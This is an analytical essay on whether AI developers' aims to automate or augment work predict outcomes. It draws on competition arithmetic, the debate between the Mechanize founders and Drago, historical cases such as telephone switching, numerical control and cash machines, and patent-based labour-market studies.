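Competition could shift the industry toward automation or augmentation even if no developer changed its aim. Suppose two developers start with $100 million each and reinvest everything they earn. If the automating developer earns 20 percent a year and the augmenting developer 10 percent, the automating developer's share of their combined capital grows every year.

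| Years | Automating developer ($ million) | Augmenting developer ($ million) | Augmenting developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 619 | 259 | 30% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 673 | 15% |
| 30 | 23,738 | 1,745 | 7% |

After thirty years the augmenting developer is 17 times its original size and still as committed to augmenting work. Its aim perfectly predicted its own products. But in year 0 each aim had half the industry's capital behind it, and anyone who expected the same split in year 30 would have been badly wrong.

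The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse it or at least stop the decline:

- **Reinvestment.** If the automating developer pays half its profits to shareholders, it also grows by 10 percent a year, and each developer keeps half the capital. If it pays out more than half, it falls behind.
- **Outside money.** If donors or a government add 12 percent to the augmenting developer's capital every year, it grows by 22 percent and holds 54 percent of the capital after ten years. Ordinary investors would be more likely to back the higher return and widen the gap.
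- **Learning.** Suppose the augmenting developer's return rises by one percentage point a year as it gains experience. Its share falls to 38 percent after ten years, then recovers, and passes half in the twenty-second year. By then it has to be earning 31 percent.
- **Falling returns.** The automating developer may exhaust the most profitable tasks, or its products may become so cheap that improving them further pays less. This is the force that keeps both technologies alive in Acemoglu's model.

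A strong aim could cause some of these changes, for example by attracting donors, but a forecaster would still do better to track funding and returns directly.

### Simultaneous inventions and unused wheels

In an October 2025 essay, Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize draw a much stronger conclusion from competition. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined which technologies humanity will develop, including AI that replaces workers entirely.

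Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the 1930s. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that, like his own, had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although the two had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies will find whatever else they choose.

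Drago replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. Before the Spanish arrived, people in Mexico and Central America made wheeled toys but not carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians think these societies had no carts because they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed the carts, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Drago also mentions a mechanical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

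Simultaneous invention is good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person, but weaker evidence that societies cannot choose which problems to work on, since Hall and Héroult were both trying to make aluminium cheaply. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented and didn't. The example of the unused wheel is weak for a different reason, which is that a society with few rivals can ignore a useful technology for far longer than an airline whose competitors have already adopted it.

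Another of the essay's examples shows that even if an invention is inevitable, who will own it can remain undecided, and ownership matters a great deal to who ends up with power. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent.

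### Failed bans and a subsidised alternative

Barnett and colleagues also argue that governments cannot stop a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government's attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within five years.

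The essay also addresses apparent exceptions. It argues that countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectric power. Nobody has cloned people, but cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. The essay considers nuclear weapons a better test, since they have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to limit them.

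Drago objects that no evidence could refute this claim. If a technology fails to appear, the claim's defenders can always reply that the technology's advantage wasn't decisive. The objection is fair, and Barnett and colleagues could meet it by stating in advance how large an advantage makes a technology unstoppable. Nuclear weapons are also an awkward test case, because countries failed to prevent them but have managed to restrain them. Governments have cut their stockpiles far below the Cold War peak, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

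Drago considers renewable energy the best precedent. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors then funded wind and solar power before they were competitive, and solar power became cheaper as producers gained experience. This strategy relied on creating a substitute that people would buy, not on banning coal, so the failure of bans isn't evidence against it.

It is less clear that augmenting AI can be such a substitute. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so a customer loses nothing by switching once solar costs no more. But an airline that buys a better tool for its mechanics still has to pay their wages, which automating their work would save. Renewable energy also relied on public subsidies, so it is better evidence of what policy can do than of what a developer's aim can.

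### Tools, agents and substitutes

The rest of the essay depends on the premise that complete substitutes for people will outcompete tools. Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with room cleaning. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, but a robot can work without one, so a manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once.

Gwern made a more detailed argument of this kind earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some writers on AI safety had hoped that developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building only tools. Gwern argues that this would be unstable, partly because the person using the tool becomes the bottleneck.

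Suppose a person and a piece of software work at the same speed, and each does half of a job that takes an hour. Replacing the person with software would save no time. If the software then becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes just over 30 minutes with the person involved. If the software can also do the person's half at its new speed, the whole job takes 36 seconds, about a fiftieth as long. So a developer that improves a tool also increases the reward for replacing its user, whatever the developer intended.

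Gwern finds this pattern in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This argument holds for performance, but buyers also care about liability and trust. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems fail at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt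 them would remain.

Autonomous AI can be more productive without every firm using it to replace people. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), autonomous AI leads to more output and more inequality between workers than AI that can only advise. Yet only some firms use it to automate knowledge work, because using an AI system inside a firm means losing what it could have produced independently.

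An agent also need not replace the person it works for. An aircraft mechanic might have one that orders parts and negotiates with suppliers while she repairs the engine. Drago's company is building personal models that are meant to work for their owners in much this way. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against AI that only gives advice, but much weaker against AI that acts for workers. But if the agent can eventually do the repairs too, an airline has no need to hire the mechanic.

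Drago offers two reasons why augmentation might compete for longer than Barnett and colleagues expect. The first is that few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so money alone cannot buy progress. Drago cites reports that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and then had to raise the offer. If such people refuse to work on automation, less committed colleagues cannot easily take their places, unlike in the example with 100 researchers. Aims therefore matter, but only while human researchers remain the bottleneck, and they matter less as AI takes over more of AI research.

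The other reason is demand. Drago expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for tools that keep them employable, and calls this a countermarket. There are more individual workers than large employers, so developers who sell to workers could get feedback sooner and improve their products faster. However, a tool will keep a worker employable only if it makes her worth more to an employer than the machine, after her wages are paid. Drago wrote in 2025, when agents were unreliable and assistive tools were clearly more useful. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the countermarket has less time to develop than it seemed to have then.

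### Whether full automation comes, and when

Participants in this debate often fail to separate the claim that full automation will arrive eventually from the claim that nobody can change when it arrives or what comes before it. Barnett and colleagues assert both, writing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. But they also accept that companies can hasten full automation and that bans can delay it, and if so, its timing is not fixed.

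Their evidence mostly supports the claim that automation will arrive eventually. Smuggled machine designs and leaked encryption software suggest that valuable technology eventually spreads despite attempts to contain it, and the bottleneck argument suggests that employers will want it. Drago's examples mostly concern when technologies arrive and in what order. An unused wheel or an early push for solar power shows that societies can develop differently for decades or centuries, but these examples are weak evidence that societies can avoid a technology permanently. Drago nearly accepts this, conceding that augmentation may not stay competitive on every task.

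Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that technology largely shapes societies but rejects the conclusion that people's choices don't matter. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor, but Keller points out that a good deal of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea. Keller thinks Britain's colonies were all going to become independent at some point, but the way it happened varied greatly. Canada and Australia gained self-rule gradually, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

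Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the Mechanize argument leaves out the possibility that people will become better at coordinating. A civilisation that could act deliberately could also choose its technologies. In the example with 40 units of machinery, coordination would remove the temptation to break ranks for a 36 percent gain and leave only the shared loss of 2 percent. But this coordination would have to develop before automation does, and include enough countries that the rest could not take over the market.

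Even Barnett is unsure about timing. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. By those estimates, wages are as likely to first fall below subsistence between 20 and 100 years from now as in the next 20. For a forecast about 2056, that uncertainty matters more than whether full automation is inevitable.

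A delay could also change who owns what when automation arrives. A mechanic who earns $79,000 a year, saves a tenth of it and gets a 5 percent return would accumulate about $99,000 in ten extra years of work. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek argues that steering AI towards helping workers would also give societies time to build other ways of sharing income, such as public stakes in AI companies. Drago adds that if automation comes first and takes away workers' incomes, they will no longer be able to pay for the tools that might have kept them employed.

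## Historical cases: what inventors intended and what followed

Past technologies offer a partial test of whether aims predict outcomes, because in a few cases people recorded their aims before anyone knew the results. Telephone switching is the clearest case. Machine tools, cash machines and personal computers are harder to interpret, because the people behind them had several aims or described their aims only decades later.

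### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2 percent of all working women in the United States had this job, and about 4 percent of those who were young, white and born in the country. (AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

Connecting calls by hand became more expensive as the network grew, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. In 1917, AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities. Callers would turn a dial, and machinery at the exchange would make the connection. In company records from that decade, AT&T projected up to 80 percent fewer operators in those cities.

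Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to work out when each city changed over. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. After a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T's projection was therefore about right, though it concerned larger cities and operators of all ages.

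Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later, using genealogists' family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married. Women who were already operators when their city changed over were less likely to be working at all than operators elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The average loss was reduced because many would have stopped working anyway as they grew older, and it was greatest for those who would have stayed in the job.

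Women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them. Many became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, while others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a large, lasting fall in wages in these cities, although wage data for the period are limited.

The later entrants did better than the task model would predict from the technology alone. Mechanical switching raised productivity only slightly, and under that model such automation should hurt workers most. Other employers offset the harm by creating work, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it also depended on conditions that AT&T's engineers could not control.

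AT&T's aim was a poor predictor of when it would automate. Inventors had a working mechanical system in the early 1890s, but only 32 percent of the company's telephones had dials by 1930, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that almost everything else AT&T did depended on how operators worked, so the company had to reorganise around the machines first. Even then, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets.

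Control of the telephone industry became more concentrated. AT&T served about half of American telephones in the early 1900s and 79 percent by the early 1930s. But it gained that share by buying independent companies, and its original monopoly had come from Bell's patents. Knowing that AT&T wanted to replace its operators would have done little to help a forecaster predict the original monopoly or the later growth.

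### Two ways to automate a machine shop

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into shape. Skilled machinists traditionally guided them by hand with cranks and levers. In the 1940s, engineers developed two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, a machinist makes the first part while a device records the machine's movements on tape, and the tape then guides the machine as it makes copies. With numerical control, a programmer calculates the tool's path from a drawing and turns it into code, so preparing the tape doesn't require a machinist.

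Industry adopted numerical control and largely abandoned record-playback. In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble argues that this was mainly a choice about power, and that managers rejected record-playback because it left them dependent on skilled workers and their unions.

Much of Noble's evidence comes from General Electric (GE), which lost a bitter strike in 1946 to a union led largely by machinists. In 1947, GE demonstrated a record-playback system that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. It stopped promoting the system after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, later recalled that numerical control moved control of the machine from the machinist to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another GE engineer, John Dutcher, remembered Bethlehem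 Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were deciding how many steel rolls to finish in a day. This fits Korinek and Stiglitz's argument that firms will pay for technology that weakens their workers' position.

The engineers' aims differed less clearly than their machines, because both groups wanted to reduce the need for skilled labour. GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to multiply the skills of a few outstanding machinists, so that firms could hire cheaper operators for everything else. Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor, co-wrote "Machines Without Men", a 1946 magazine article about an imagined factory floor with no workers. He then built one of the first record-playback systems, which still needed a machinist to make the tapes.

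Record-playback might therefore have kept machinists in a strong position, even though its inventors had no such aim. The evidence for this is slight but suggestive. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines in use in Britain. Their machinists still controlled the work and earned the same as on conventional machines. Christenson doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions about the work to the planning department.

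Leaver and GE arrived at nearly the same record-playback system in the same year, apparently without knowing of each other's work, and at least three other inventors in North America had similar ideas. The method was workable, and it was standard in robotics for decades. But it did not prevail in machine tools, where it had no buyer as large as the one behind numerical control. This counts against the Mechanize founders' suggestion that independent invention shows a technology is bound to prevail.

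### The Air Force as customer

John Parsons, a subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, wanted a computer to position the cutting tool for shapes that were very hard to machine by hand. He sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine three years later. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) puts military spending on the technology at at least $62 million over ten years. Only one toolmaker had been interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and other toolmakers quickly joined in.

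The Air Force also shaped the design by requiring machines that could move along five axes and a single programming language for all its contractors. The resulting language needed large computers and highly skilled programmers, and Noble argues that its adoption as a standard held back simpler languages for a decade. Since the government was paying, toolmakers had little reason to make the machines affordable. Small firms, which made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971, struggled to buy them.

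This could have happened even if the Air Force had no wish to weaken machinists. Record-playback could reproduce only what a person could already do, which ruled out the most complex aircraft parts. Both recording and playback introduced errors, and some visitors thought GE's demonstration model, with about 200 electronic tubes, was too complex for a workshop. GE then offered record-playback only to toolmakers, not to the firms that might have used it.

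Noble reports all these problems but considers the reliance on machinists' skill decisive. Most of the testimony about managers' motives comes from engineers looking back about thirty years later. In at least one older record, a designer of numerical control systems called it an "unfavorable feature" of manual programming that machine operators made so many of the decisions. One designer's preference doesn't show whether GE would have kept record-playback if the system had been more accurate or the Air Force had ordered it.

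*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes most academic reviews of the book as positive, and one reviewer predicted that it would become a classic. But the labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, called his approach dogmatic and pointed out that what corporate managers did differed from what the military envisaged. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but objected that Noble neglected economic explanations and basic chronology. Noble later described the book as a contribution to the labour movement.

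Brody's objection is the most relevant to forecasting. If the Air Force wanted complicated wings, GE's customers wanted control over their workshops, and MIT's engineers wanted an interesting problem, a forecaster had no single aim to predict from and would have done better to ask who was paying.

### What numerical control did to machinists

In the late 1960s the sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed large workshops that used numerical control and found that planning had moved from the shop floor to the office. Smaller workshops may have been different. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that machinists there still controlled the process and now planned the cuts as well. Kuttner had never seen a workshop adopt the technology successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge.

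Kuttner also claimed that small workshops had about 90 percent of the machines. James Fallows, the journalist who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with survey figures showing that plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of them. Fallows still found Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably deprives workers of skill unpersuasive. Both accounts of the shop floor could be true, since an aircraft factory and a workshop with nine employees can use the same machine very differently. This is consistent with Noble's argument in his 1979 essay that the relative strength of managers and workers determines how a machine is used, so the results often differ from what its designers expected.

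Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, measured the effects on employment from about 1970. They calculated each industry's exposure from its mix of tools in 1958 and the speed at which foreign toolmakers switched each type of tool to computer control. The table compares industries whose exposure differed by 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990.

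| Outcome in the more exposed industry | Difference |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| Workers with a high school education or less | −14% to −21% |
| Workers with a college degree | +19% |
| Labour share | −1.6 percentage points |
| Non-union jobs | −15% |
| Union jobs | No clear change |

These estimates rest on only seven groups of industries, but they are consistent with the aim of reducing skilled manual work. Results for 722 local labour markets are more reassuring about overall employment. Where metalworking lost jobs, other manufacturing gained about as many, and some metalworkers returned to college.

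Unions appear to have made a large difference. Unionised workers kept their jobs, unlike non-union workers who faced machines with the same original purpose. About 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unions accepted the machines in return for job guarantees, but they cannot rule out from their data that unionised firms adopted the technology more slowly.

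American toolmakers lost control of the technology their government had paid for. In the 1960s Japanese companies, with their own government's support, developed cheaper and less precise machines for small and medium-sized manufacturers. By 1981 they had more than 60 percent of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and American companies had about 10 percent. Fallows noted that prices were falling and that the smallest American workshops were increasing their share of the machines. Numerical control therefore favored large firms partly because of who its first customer was, and their advantage shrank once toolmakers designed for other customers.

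### Bank tellers

Many economists cite the cash machine as evidence that a technology can automate a job's main task without reducing the number of jobs. What its makers intended is poorly documented. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* describes cash machines as starting out as a way to automate tellers' services, but this account is retrospective, written in 1999.

Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. The economist James Bessen assembled the teller employment figures from scattered sources, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

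Bessen's explanation, also given in the AEI post, is that cheaper branches led banks to open more. Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes his estimate that an average urban branch went from about 21 tellers to 13. A bank with 100 such branches would then need 1,300 tellers instead of 2,100, and would have to open about 62 more branches to employ as many as before. Banks expanded on that scale partly because deregulation allowed them to. Someone who had correctly guessed the inventors' intent and the number of tellers each branch would lose could still have got total teller employment wrong by overlooking changes in banking law.

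This changed after 2002, and the United States now has far fewer tellers than it did when cash machines were spreading. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a 15 percent fall in teller jobs between 2022 and 2023. That is implausibly steep for one year and may be a longer-range projection mistaken for a count, but teller jobs are clearly declining. Customers who can deposit a cheque by phone have less reason to visit a branch, and banks have been closing branches.

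The forecast that machines would replace tellers looked wrong for decades, then came true largely because of a different technology. Cash machines took over part of the work in a branch but made branches worth expanding. Mobile banking later reduced the need for branches and for the work tellers still did there.

Teller numbers also don't show what happened to individual tellers. The Ford School mentions some evidence that banks have been hiring more tellers with college degrees, at higher wages, to advise customers and sell to them. That could mean the job became more skilled, that graduates took it from people without degrees, or both. No one seems to have followed the original tellers through their careers the way Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators.

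It is also unclear who gained control. Cash machine networks let banks reach customers far from their branches but required large investments, which probably favoured big banks, though this would be hard to separate from the effect of deregulation.

### Computers that were meant to help people think

Augmentation has been an explicit aim in computing since at least 1960. In a paper from that year, which Acemoglu and colleagues quote, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no brain had thought before. He thought this partnership might be temporary, since machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, but he believed the years before then could be extraordinarily creative.

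Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned a similar hope into a research programme. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed designing computers, working methods and training together so that people could solve harder problems. The Air Force paid for the report, as it had for numerical control. In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and a way for two people in different places to work on the same text. Companies such as Xerox and Apple later developed some of these ideas into the personal computer.

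The products achieved their aim. Hundreds of millions of people use a mouse and linked documents, mostly for things they could not do as well without a computer. But the computers of the time were far from the partner that Licklider imagined. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that traditional computers were good at following exact rules, which made them almost perfectly suited to automating routine tasks and of little help with judgement. Businesses bought them to automate those tasks.

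This helps explain why computers mainly benefited educated workers, as Agrawal and colleagues observed. An analyst with a spreadsheet could test many more assumptions in an afternoon. Typists also got faster machines, but managers could now type their own letters. Computers later reduced office jobs of the kind that had absorbed would-be telephone operators in the 1920s. Acemoglu and colleagues report that real wages for American workers without a college education have grown slowly over the past four and a half decades, and fell in some decades. Trade, weaker unions and other changes also contributed to this, but it is hard to argue that personal computing raised the value of ordinary workers' skills in general.

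Dozens of companies made compatible personal computers, and almost anyone could write and sell software for them. But in 1999 a US federal court found that Microsoft had supplied more than 90 percent of the operating systems for these computers in every year of the previous decade. Users wanted the system with the most software, and software companies wrote for the system with the most users. This cycle would have favoured a single supplier whether people used their computers to augment their work or to automate it.

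### Aims and outcomes compared

| Technology | Aim | Who chose the design | Workers at first | Workers later | Who gained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical telephone switching | Replace most operators | AT&T | Operators lost jobs and pay | New entrants found other work | AT&T, mainly through acquisitions |
| Record-playback | Need fewer skilled machinists | Independent inventors and GE engineers | A few British machinists kept control and pay | Little effect, since few firms used it | No one |
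| Numerical control | Make complex parts without relying on machinists | The Air Force and MIT | Planning moved to the office in large workshops | Fewer production jobs, except in unions | Managers in large plants; Japanese toolmakers |
| Cash machines | Automate tellers' services | Banks and their suppliers | Teller numbers held steady | Far fewer tellers | Unclear, perhaps large banks |
| Personal computing | Help people solve harder problems | Researchers, then computer companies | Educated workers gained | Routine office work declined | Microsoft in operating systems |

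In these cases, inventors' aims predicted which tasks a machine would take over or assist with much better than they predicted who would prosper, and they were the worst at predicting who would gain control. Patents, acquisitions, military orders, Japanese industrial policy and the economics of operating systems all affected who gained control more than whether anyone meant to replace workers.

Five technologies are too few to establish a general rule. If each outcome had an even chance of matching its aim, at least four of the five would match by luck about 19 percent of the time. Whether an outcome counts as a match also depends on which year and which workers one considers. The aim of replacing tellers had failed by 2002 but had largely succeeded by 2026, and mechanical switching badly hurt some operators but not younger women.

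Famous cases are also a biased sample, because writers tend to retell the ones that surprised people. Suppose inventors' aims correctly predict the outcome for 80 of 100 technologies, and writers make all 20 exceptions famous but only 10 of the others. Someone who knew only the 30 famous cases would conclude that aims fail to predict the outcome two times out of three. Statistical studies of many technologies are less vulnerable to this bias.

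The records of intent also vary in reliability. AT&T's engineers were making an internal projection and had some reason to be accurate. Licklider and Engelbart were promoting research they wanted others to fund, and Noble was writing on behalf of workers whom he thought managers had wronged. If Noble chose the engineers' most revealing remarks, the table makes the aim of numerical control look more hostile to machinists than it was.

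These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because each technology automated a limited range of tasks. Young women who could no longer become operators could still become typists, because no machine yet did a typist's work. Metalworkers could move to factories that worked with wood or plastic, where computer-controlled tools arrived only decades later. If AI automated the work of operators, typists and metalworkers at about the same time, later entrants might fare no better than the incumbents did.

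## Patent and labour-market studies

Researchers can use patents to study thousands of technologies at once, including many too minor to interest historians. They judge from a patent's text whether an invention replaces people's work or adds to it, then look at employment and pay in the occupations it concerns. For AI, payroll records allow a similar comparison. These studies test how technology affects workers' position, but none records what the inventors intended.

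### Sorting patents by what they resemble

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They count a patent as automating if it resembles the tasks that workers perform, as listed in a government dictionary. They count a patent as augmenting if it resembles the job titles in the Census Bureau's index, which they treat as a description of what the occupation produces.

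The comparison relies on software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about related things get similar numbers even if they share no words. For each decade, Autor and colleagues kept the most similar 15 percent of pairings. They gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

Many of the results are intuitive. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor counts as automating for mail handlers, and a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting for the occupation that includes nail technicians. A 1979 "wash-and-wear coat" counts as automating for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, although its inventor may only have wanted to make a better coat. One patent can also do both, as with a "system and method for securing data" that augments computer scientists and automates the work of office machine operators. Digital maps similarly helped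 new taxi drivers and hurt established ones.

Augmentation here includes better tools for existing tasks as well as new products and services that require new kinds of expertise, so it overlaps with new task creation.

### Job titles that were not there in 1940

Autor and colleagues used job titles to measure new work. Americans describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When clerks repeatedly find descriptions that match no existing title, managers decide whether to add one. The bureau added titles for wind turbine technicians in 2010 and cybersecurity analysts in 2018. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones.

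"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60 percent of people employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the US Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

This widely quoted figure is approximate, because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 30 percent of its workers hold them. They checked this against the 1940 census, for which people's own descriptions of their jobs survive. The number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles, which suggests the estimate could be too high. But the bureau seldom removes extinct titles, which inflates the number of old ones and pushes the estimate down.

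A new title also does not always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but people had been recommending wine in restaurants long before. The bureau adds a title only once enough people use it, so the 60 percent are people in specialties that were absent or rare in 1940.

Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. For people without a college education, low-paid personal and health services replaced most of the new middle-paid work. An economy can therefore keep creating new tasks while many workers' prospects get worse.

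### Opposite effects on employment

Occupations that attract many augmenting patents usually attract many automating ones too, with a correlation of 0.74 from 1980 to 2018. Automating patents therefore seem to predict new job titles when considered alone. When Autor and colleagues include both kinds of patent in the analysis, new titles appear about 2 percent faster in an occupation with 10 percent more augmenting patents, and the effect of automating patents is close to zero.

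It is harder to show that patents cause changes in employment, because a growing occupation may attract inventors. Autor and colleagues addressed this by using breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Breakthroughs predict which occupations will attract many patents two decades later. If nobody could foresee when the breakthroughs would come, and they affected jobs only through later inventions, the method isolates the effect of patents on employment.

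By these estimates, an occupation with twice as many augmenting patents as another in the same industry grows by about 2.5 percent more per decade, and one with twice as many automating patents grows by about 2.9 percent less. In an occupation with twice as many of both, the effects nearly cancel. The mix of automation and augmentation in a field's inventions is therefore a much better predictor of its employment growth than the number of inventions.

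The second assumption is open to doubt because an old breakthrough could easily affect jobs directly while firms are still adopting it. AT&T, for example, was still replacing operators more than 80 years after inventors had a working mechanical switch. The simpler estimates, which don't rely on breakthroughs, have the same signs but are about a quarter to two fifths as large.

Automation also seems to have become more harmful. Its estimated harm to employment was about 80 percent larger after 1980 than before, while the benefit from augmentation fell by almost half. However, the pre-1980 estimate for automation is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and Autor and colleagues warn that their measures cannot settle the question.

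New work depended on demand as well as invention. Chinese import competition slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, while a changing population sped it up by raising demand for workers such as nurses and waiters. All these results compare occupations with each other. If automation moves workers from one occupation to another, the comparison shows a large gap even though total employment may not have changed.

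### Following people instead of occupations

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) links patents to the tax records of individual workers and finds that labour-saving technology lowers earnings for manual and office workers alike, at all ages and pay levels. Augmenting technology raises an occupation's total wages, but mostly because more people join it. New entrants earn more, while existing workers earn less, particularly if they are older, well paid and in white-collar jobs.

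Skills tied to older technology would explain this. Experienced draughtsmen lose part of their advantage when their firm buys design software, even if it then hires more designers. The result supports the suspicion that Acemoglu and colleagues' hypothetical Assistant could help mechanics in general while hurting some experienced ones.

According to slides on the study, Kogan and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 whether each task in an occupation was routine, meaning that a worker could do it by following explicit rules. It labelled 62 percent as routine. Breakthroughs that resemble routine tasks count as labour-saving, and those that resemble the remaining tasks count as augmenting. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a patented technology could do work that people used to do. It answered yes for 86 percent of the occupations most similar to the technology and 4 percent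 of the least similar.

Job loss accounts for half to two thirds of the effect of labour-saving technology on earnings. Labour-saving technology also lowered labour's industry-level share of income, as the task model predicts. Augmenting technology may have raised it slightly, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both types raised productivity, which somewhat benefited other workers in the same industry.

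The method depends on the assumption that machines replace people in routine tasks and help them with everything else. That was reasonable for most twentieth-century technology but is much less so for AI, which can draft a legal argument or write a program without step-by-step rules. So for their AI projection, Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge separately which tasks AI could take over and which it could support.

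One projection is that AI will lower the earnings of today's workers by an average of 4 percent over five years, before any benefit from higher productivity in their industries. Automation accounts for a loss of 2.7 percent. Help from AI adds 5 percent, but existing skills lose 6.2 percent of their value as the technology changes. In this model, average earnings would fall slightly even if AI automated nothing, so AI built only to augment work would still harm many of the people it was meant to help. The projection assumes that every industry adopts AI equally, so it is a rough guide at best.

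### Robots in three countries

Industrial robots are among the clearest cases of automation, since they take over tasks such as welding and lifting, but their effects on employment differ between countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* reviews three of the main studies. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and found lower employment and wages where industries were more exposed to robots. Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced workers from German manufacturing, but total local employment didn't fall by a similar amount, because service jobs grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots increased employment, because firms produced and sold more.

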